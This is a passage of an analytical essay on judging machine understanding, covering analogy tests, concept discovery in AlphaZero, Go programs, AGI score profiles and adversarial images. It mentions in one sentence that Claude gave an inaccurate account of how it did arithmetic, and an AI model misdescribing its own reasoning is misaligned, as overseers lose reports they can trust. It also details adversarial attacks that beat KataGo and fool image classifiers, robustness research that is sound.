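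Morgan's canon protects against only one kind of error. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls another "anthropofabulation", which means defining mental abilities by reference to people while exaggerating how well people perform. The sentences on which people score 47.1 per cent and the bicycles that many people cannot draw show why researchers should measure human performance instead of assuming it. In 2020, Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. Researchers now use a term from animal psychology, "species-fair", for comparisons in which each side faces similar demands. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice for avoiding bias in either direction: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

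Melanie Mitchell makes that advice more specific in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture she gave in 2025. She recommends testing AI systems the way psychologists test infants and animals and, above all, looking for other explanations of a result and designing experiments to rule them out.

Mitchell's main example is a 2007 study of infants who watched a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the infants usually reached for the helper afterwards. They seemed to prefer kindness. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when the helper got it to the top. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer pushed it down, the infants preferred the hinderer. The first group replied that the new puppet shows had made the climber's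 goal less clear. In 2024 researchers from 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely pursue a claim for this long.

She also recommends varying test questions, studying the mechanisms behind the answers, analysing errors and publishing negative results. Her group's work on a simpler version of the ARC puzzles shows why a score alone is not enough. The group asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, the models gave the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people, so the scores overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas. When the puzzles were images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid, so the scores understated their grasp.

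### Letter strings and excuses

If researchers count every success as competence and attribute every failure to auxiliary factors, no test could show that a model lacks an ability. A dispute about analogies illustrates this problem.

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types of letter-string analogy better than the average of 57 students. One such problem is:

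a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter advances by one. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar problems in its training data. When they tested it with a made-up alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one, its performance fell.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) investigated this suspicion further in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave people and three GPT models alphabets in which between two and 20 letters had changed places, as well as alphabets of symbols. If b and u swap places, for example, b comes after t, so q r s t should become q r s b. Anyone who answers q r s u is still using the ordinary alphabet. On the simplest problems, people remained accurate while the models got much worse. On the more complex ones, both did badly even with the ordinary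 alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one, and the models were usually right. This makes it hard to attribute their errors to the unfamiliar alphabets alone, although finding a letter on request is easier than working out that an analogy calls for it.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that language models struggle with these problems because they are bad at counting, which is needed to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used only to find the positions of letters. People clearly outperformed ordinary GPT-4 but did not differ significantly from the version with code (p = 0.496).

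This is the right kind of test, since it removes the supposed obstacle and leaves the analogy for the model to solve. But Webb and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so the improvement might have come from the code, the extra computation or both. Either would support the claim that an auxiliary factor was responsible, but only an improvement from the code would support their claim about counting.

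Counting doesn't explain all of the models' failures either. In another of the original tests, the solver fills in a missing number in a grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, people did as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on people or the models. The models may struggle with the moved gap because they are used to continuing a text, not filling a gap in the middle of it. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation from counting and needs its own test.

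Some arithmetic shows how much such excuses can explain. A failure is evidence against competence to the extent that it is more likely without the competence than with it:

strength of evidence = P(failure without competence) / P(failure with competence)

Suppose a test is so demanding that 80 per cent of competent systems fail it, along with 99 per cent of the others. A single failure is then very weak evidence against competence, with a strength of 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24. But if a system fails ten such tests and their demands are unrelated, the combined strength is (0.99 / 0.80)¹⁰ ≈ 8.4. It may be reasonable to blame any one failure on the test's demands, but it becomes harder to explain all ten that way. And if someone claims that a failure is equally likely with or without the competence, the same must be true of a success, so passing the test could not have been evidence of competence either.

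Millière and Rathkopf suggest that an auxiliary demand must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the competence being tested. The best way to show the first is to remove the demand and see whether performance recovers. The second condition rules out help that performs the tested task for the system. If code had solved the whole analogy, the result would not have been evidence about GPT-4's reasoning. Lampinen's objection to the nested-sentence study is that the models had to work out what the test required. This demand meets both conditions, because knowing what a test requires is not part of grammar, and the models improved once they had examples.

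Clever Hans also shows how a good control can rule out an excuse for failure. The horse failed when he couldn't see the questioner, and an admirer might have said that the change upset him. But he also failed when he could see a questioner who didn't know the answer, and that should not have upset a horse that could do arithmetic.

### People as the yardstick

A sceptic could object that we have no standard for judging machines except ourselves. People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learned from what people wrote. If a model's abilities don't resemble ours, it is unclear why we should call them "reasoning" or "understanding".

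Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. They borrow the idea of an "investigative kind" from the philosopher Ali Boyle, and treat a human ability as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements. Researchers might start by looking for humanlike memory, find a mechanism that shares only some of its features, and revise their categories to fit. They also insist that whether a model has an ability must be an empirical question. If reasoning were defined as something only neurons can do, no computer could reason, but only because of the definition. They therefore compare the procedures that people and machines follow, regardless of what carries them out.

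Searle tied understanding to the causal powers of the brain, so he would reject that last step. Millière and Rathkopf's reply works better for abilities such as tracking a subject across a nested clause than for understanding in Searle's sense, because a fair test can settle most of the disagreement about such abilities.

Revising categories also carries a risk. If researchers can redefine an ability whenever a model fails to show the human version, they have another way to excuse every failure. A new category is worth adopting only if it helps predict what the model will do in untried cases, including those where it will fail.

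## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters who studied them

Human ability is a poor standard for judging a program that plays chess better than any human. Such a program may share some concepts with chess players and have others that they lack. Researchers have looked for both kinds in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Training adjusts the network to match the results of the search and the outcomes of the games, which makes the next search better.

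### Learning what a queen is worth

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network at different points in its training. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. Some functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with formulas for features such as king safety. The team wrote 116 others, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes to read each concept from the network's activity in positions from human games.

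For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about training step 32,000 of a million. After that they did much better, and most of the improvement came in the first ten of the network's 20 layers. They did worse on the raw board and on an untrained network than on the trained one, so training had made the information easier to read.

Some concepts later became harder to read again. After step 100,000, the probes read material, the total value of each side's pieces, less well from the later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats also matched the network's activity less closely as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human versions of these concepts, or it may only have stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read, just as Othello-GPT's discs were hard to read as black or white.

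To find out which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its estimate of the winner from the human concepts alone:

predicted estimate = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the value of a concept in the position, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Material and space had a detectable influence by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) had a detectable influence only after step 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from about step 32,000. In a separate calculation that used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. These correlations do not prove that the network calculates its estimate this way.

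Kramnik assessed games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material. It lost all 100 of its games against the version from step 32,000. The later version still underestimated attacks on its king, but by step 128,000 AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. Kramnik's account agrees with the measurements about what came first. This makes it more credible that AlphaZero's understanding of chess developed gradually, from counting pieces to judging when to sacrifice them.

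### Two histories of the first move

White can begin a game of chess with any of 20 moves. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely AlphaZero and human players spread their choices by calculating the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the ith move. When all 20 first moves are equally likely, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero's entropy started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves (2^2.86 ≈ 7.3). Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly all recorded games began with the king's pawn advancing two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits, equivalent to 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves.

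This contrast does not show that people and networks learn chess in fundamentally different ways. The human records come from fairly strong players who had learned from one another, whereas AlphaZero began training by playing random moves. McGrath and colleagues leave the cause open.

AlphaZero's play also differed from one training run to the next. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good: a knight move called the Berlin Defence and a one-square pawn move. Two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. AlphaZero may therefore have no single way of playing the opening to compare with the human one.

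McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the network's later layers. Their probes could not have identified an unknown concept there, because a probe needs examples that someone has already labelled.

### Finding a concept without a name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's search to look for superhuman concepts, meaning distinctions that a system uses to outperform people and that people did not have before. Their method assumes that a good plan usually pursues or avoids something, even if nobody has a word for it.

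For each position, they took the sequence of moves that the search preferred and compared it with one that it rated lower. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity, v, that separated the two:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here z⁺ is the activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ the activity along the other. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, which measures how far the activity lies in the direction v. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality reverses.

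Suppose that the activity consisted of just two numbers, (5, 1) for the preferred sequence and (1, 4) for the other. The direction (1, 0) would separate them, since 5 is more than 1. So would (0, −1), since −1 is more than −4. A second comparison, between (4, 6) and (2, 2), rules out (0, −1), because −6 is less than −2. The real layers had up to 16,384 numbers, so Schut and colleagues compared each preferred sequence with several others that left it at different points. Among the directions that met all the conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to leave most entries at zero and keep only what the comparisons require. (The calculation has to exclude a direction made up entirely of zeros, which would meet every condition trivially.)

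The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The right move in such a position probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late.

### Teachability and novelty

A direction found this way may represent a familiar idea or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether a second network could learn each concept from examples. They collected more positions that met the same conditions and called them prototypes. The second network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. It was trained on some of the prototypes to imitate the final version's move probabilities, then tested on the rest.

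Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, improved significantly less. The students trained on prototypes needed 50 passes to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This selection removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, then calculated a set of basic directions for each. They tried to rebuild every concept from both sets:

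novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they used. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score compares games, which are an imperfect record of what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent. The score also has no minimum difference, so a concept could pass by a tiny margin. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so it is not surprising that directions from those games often describe them better than directions from human games do. A concept that passes is a good candidate for being new to people, but experts need to judge whether it is.

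### A detour by a bishop

In one of the published puzzles, White must choose where to put a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster who attempted it chose e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can attack it by moving to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and the position is the same as the one the grandmaster would have reached, except that the black pawn is on h6.

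Black castles behind that pawn, and a few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White does not win the material back at once but keeps developing the other pieces, and Black's king is vulnerable because the pawn has moved. White is better with the pawn on h6 and would be losing otherwise.

Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues admit it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description is that White exploits tactical weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of its pieces. When they mapped the concept's relations to familiar ones, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These descriptions are so broad that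 they would fit many ordinary games, so the direction may combine several related ideas.

### The grandmasters' results

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, 13 in all, with no overlap between players. In the first phase, they tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. In the second, they had a fixed amount of time to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

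An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The percentages below follow from the numbers of puzzles solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 | 6 |

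The fourth player's reported gain of 6 points does not match the numbers of puzzles solved. A later score of seven out of 16 would give that gain, so it was probably calculated with the wrong number of puzzles, or the published table contains a misprint. Either way, the player solved only one more puzzle than before. Together, the four players went from solving 13 out of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent).

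The players' comments fit this picture of difficult but learnable material. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural" and hard to spot. More informative than the praise was the grandmaster's explanation that the quiet queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and puts the queen in a better place for the later sacrifice. Giving such an explanation is one of the things Hills expects of someone who grasps why something is so, and AlphaZero cannot do it because it has no language.

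### Did they learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that four people is a very small sample. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The average is correct (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 have a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly than with the reported standard error.

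A more serious weakness is that the study describes a control for the student networks but none for the grandmasters. We therefore cannot tell how much the grandmasters would have improved by studying any set of AlphaZero's games, or just by getting used to the puzzles. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the two tests, so neither test was deliberately made harder, but with four puzzles per concept, a large difference in difficulty by chance is quite possible.

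The players may also have learned something simpler than the concepts. Suppose a grandmaster is torn between a natural move and a strange one. Before training, he plays the natural move and gets no credit. After studying a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero avoided the obvious move, he picks the strange one and gets the puzzle right, although he has learned only that these puzzles have strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious moves anyway and so should be harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but it would have been a better test to have each grandmaster study only some of the concepts and then attempt puzzles on both the studied and unstudied ones. If scores rose only for the studied concepts, a general preference for strange moves could not explain the improvement.

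### New to people, but within their reach

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from a few examples and without new words. Schut and colleagues place the concepts at the frontier of human understanding, which seems about right. The bishop's detour uses ideas that every strong player knows, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing material. The combination surprised the experts, as did the low value AlphaZero placed on keeping its queen. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have stronger habits than AlphaZero about which ideas belong in which positions. If so, AlphaZero understands these positions better than grandmasters do, but largely in terms they can recognise.

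The study could hardly have found anything more alien, because its teachability filter would have kept from the grandmasters any concept that no student could pick up from examples. The 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed are also not a measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. Some may have been familiar ideas, and others may have applied to a single position or meant nothing at all.

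The filter is an imperfect guide to human learning. The student was an earlier AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher, so it may have learned easily from examples that would baffle a person. Grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts that passed the filter, though there were too few puzzles to show that those concepts are unlearnable. A person could also learn something that the student could not, for example by asking what happens if Black does not move the pawn to h6. Schut and colleagues propose letting players question AlphaZero in this way in future studies.

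Later work has looked for more concepts and questioned how far such knowledge applies beyond standard chess. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares good and bad plans, but uses sparse autoencoders, the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. It examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search but drops to nearly amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The network's knowledge seems to depend heavily on familiar arrangements. AlphaZero might do better because it searches ahead, but if one of its concepts failed in Chess960, that concept would be less deep than its success in standard chess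 suggests.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players have improved by studying AI moves, and notes that models can now justify their actions in English. Such explanations could make teaching much easier than it was with AlphaZero's unlabelled puzzles. However, an explanation need not describe how the system chose its move. Claude, for example, claimed to have carried the 1 when it had added the numbers another way. A player might still improve by following such an explanation, but the idea he learned would not necessarily be the machine's concept.

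## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Computers overtook the best Go players almost two decades after they overtook the best chess players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. If the opponent fills every empty point next to a group, they remove the whole group from the board. Strong players therefore spend much of a game judging which groups will survive.

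### Move 37

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned that pressing an opponent from that height gives away too much territory along the side. Google DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, which was AlphaGo's estimate for a human player. The professional Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, said the move "goes against all conventional teaching", according to Google Arts & Culture.

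A single move is weak evidence of a superhuman concept, though Schut and colleagues cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, and nobody can tell from it alone what distinction led AlphaGo to play it. It would be better evidence if people learned something from such programs that they could use in their own games.

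### What professionals learned

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a freely available program that is much stronger than any person, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo preferred. The smaller the difference, the higher they rated the human move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

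Play also became more original. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence of play differ from every earlier game on record. These novel moves began to come earlier in the game. Before 2016, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Other moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so novel moves were only 0.09 points worse on average.

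Professionals apparently learned something from the programs that they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising moves. Shin and colleagues found that even the human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, had improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also gave better replies immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

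The study does not identify what the professionals learned, and it has no comparison group without access to the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have also become much more like a Go program's since 2017, when the public gained access to one. This is evidence that the programs caused the improvement, but it also raises a question about the quality index, because a player who copied KataGo's mistakes would score well on it. KataGo's evaluations are excellent in ordinary games but can be badly wrong in others.

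### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. It played a fixed copy of KataGo over and over, and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first successful version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Once the researchers had blocked this trick, a new attacker found a more interesting weakness:

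1. The attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
4. When the attacker fills the last of these points, it captures the entire ring.

A competent human player in KataGo's position would notice the danger and save the ring in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

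Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines its network with a search. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

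People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have used the ring to beat several more top Go programs.

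### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences:

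| Program under attack | Method | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with practice on rings | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more practice | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with still more practice | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
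| New program with a transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, and the attacker arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. The attack works less well when KataGo searches further.

Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against each attacker it had practised with. But a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power, beat the final version in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps. At 4,096 steps it won only 4 per cent, so the training gave some protection.

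KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. The transformer can combine information from distant points directly, but it also lost to the ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in those games, and never meet an opponent that exposes the method's weakness.

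They also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and think that practice against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The three reasonable repairs they tested failed, but this doesn't rule out others.

### Shallow, incomplete or alien?

KataGo's grasp of capture looks shallow. A group is captured when it has no empty points next to it, whether or not it forms a ring. People find different versions of the ring about equally easy to defend against, presumably because they apply this rule to all of them. KataGo needed training against each version, and even then a slightly different ring could beat it.

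KataGo's understanding of Go is better described as deep with a gap than as shallow. Almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and KataGo judges most such positions better than the best players do. The gap seems to be the lack of a general way of judging groups that also works for rings. If KataGo had lacked only a single fact, practice on a few rings should have supplied it.

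KataGo's combination of abilities is certainly alien, since no person could beat every champion and repeatedly fail to notice that a large ring of stones was about to die. But the mistake may come from a crude version of the ordinary idea of a safe group, and professionals seem to have learned from programs like KataGo without acquiring an inhuman way of thinking. Wang and Tseng's experiments give much better evidence of uneven abilities than of alien concepts. Researchers would need to trace how the network judges a ring to find out whether its concepts are alien too.

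### Ranking players and minds on one line

The attacker also creates a problem for anyone who wants to rank Go players by skill. Under the rating system common in chess and Go, the expected score of player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R(A) and R(B) are their ratings. The player with the higher rating should score more than half. But KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. KataGo would need a higher rating than the amateurs, who would need a higher rating than the attacker, which would need a higher rating than KataGo. No three numbers can satisfy all of these conditions. Ratings work well among ordinary opponents, but even in one game they cannot represent every difference in ability.

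In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking general intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. There are a huge number of both and no neutral way to weight them, so any formula that reduced them to one number would have equally plausible alternatives that gave very different results. People are a poor standard too, since we do well at the tasks our species evolved to handle but cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

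They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it does not. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. One absurd mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

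This is a good argument against drawing broad conclusions about KataGo's intelligence from a narrow failure, but losing to the ring is still strong evidence of a flaw in its understanding of capture. The comparison with illusions is also imperfect, because someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can check them with a ruler. KataGo's nearest equivalent is its search, which usually failed to correct the mistake even with ten million steps.

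There is still a case for a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, *g*. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the widely used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places *g* above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and those above dozens of narrow ones. A single number discards detail, but it can predict a good deal when the abilities rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a pattern found in one species may not hold for machines. Researchers can test this by measuring machines' abilities separately and checking how closely they correlate.

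### Ten scores and a total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the same theory to general-purpose AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed meaning. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth ten points each. For OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 they report these scores:

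| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven. It gets full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, which would include remembering a story's events or a user's corrections after a delay. A person with that profile would need constant care. Both models are now out of date, so the scores illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

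A single ranking works for these two models because GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on seven, so it comes out ahead however the abilities are weighted. But the size of its total depends on how the scores are weighted and combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system get nine points for speed while it remembers nothing, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* varies the kind of average used to combine the scores. GPT-5 gets 57 per cent with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, because one of its scores is zero. Both averages are reasonable, which is the difficulty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

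The ten scores also stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so full marks in mathematics could mean competence or brilliance. KataGo would score close to zero, because the tests cover almost nothing it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify whether success counts when it depends on a person's prompts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing each system with a sample of people on ten faculties, which could show whether the system is at the median or in the top 1 per cent for each, but the profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

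### What to claim about KataGo

A profile of a general-purpose system is too coarse to describe a failure within one game. We can use the five-step procedure of Chen and colleagues to state more precisely what KataGo understands.

Their procedure starts by specifying the system, which might be all programs that learn by self-play, one trained network, a network with extra resources, or a person and a program working together. The best evidence here concerns KataGo's strongest network of 2022, playing with 4,096 search steps per move. Later networks were trained on rings, and a network plays worse without search.

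The next step is to specify a narrower target than "Go", because the evidence supports different conclusions about different parts of the game. Two narrower targets are how to play the positions that arise in ordinary games and when an opponent can capture a large ring of stones.

The next choice is between an ability-based and a model-based account of understanding, either of which could include further requirements. KataGo would easily meet a requirement about its history, since it learned Go by playing it, but if understanding required conscious experience, the game records would be largely irrelevant.

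The fourth step is to check that the evidence fits the claim. Wins and losses are direct evidence about KataGo's abilities but only indirect evidence about its representations. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26, and training on rings changed those same parts. These parts seem to be connected with the weakness, but the finding does not show how the network judges whether a group is safe. The evidence therefore supports a claim about KataGo's abilities much better than one about its representations.

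Judged by its abilities, the 2022 version of KataGo, with 4,096 search steps per move, understands the positions of ordinary Go games better than the best human players, but has a poor understanding of when an opponent can capture a large ring of stones. Amateurs understand these captures better, so saying that KataGo understands Go better than any human being is an overclaim. It would be too dismissive, though, to say that it does not understand Go and only repeats memorised patterns, because it plays superbly in positions that have never occurred before. The description of its weakness would need changing for later versions, which could defend against the original ring but still lost to variations on it.

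## Predictive patterns that people do not see in pictures, eyes and proteins

KataGo's mistakes with rings may come from a crude version of an idea that people already have. Some of the strangest mistakes made by image classifiers, the networks that sort photographs into categories, may instead come from patterns that help identify what is in a picture but that people cannot see.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a famous case in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could not detect the change, but a network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Most researchers assumed that such errors came from noise, meaning accidental details of the training images that the network had learned.

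If a pattern like this is more than noise, it might be a property that people have no concept of, a familiar property that the network measures more finely than people do, or a correlation that holds in one collection of images and fails elsewhere. Only the first would make the network's understanding alien.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns were noise by training networks on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

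1. They took a photograph, of a dog for example, and chose a new class for it, such as cat.
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training images.
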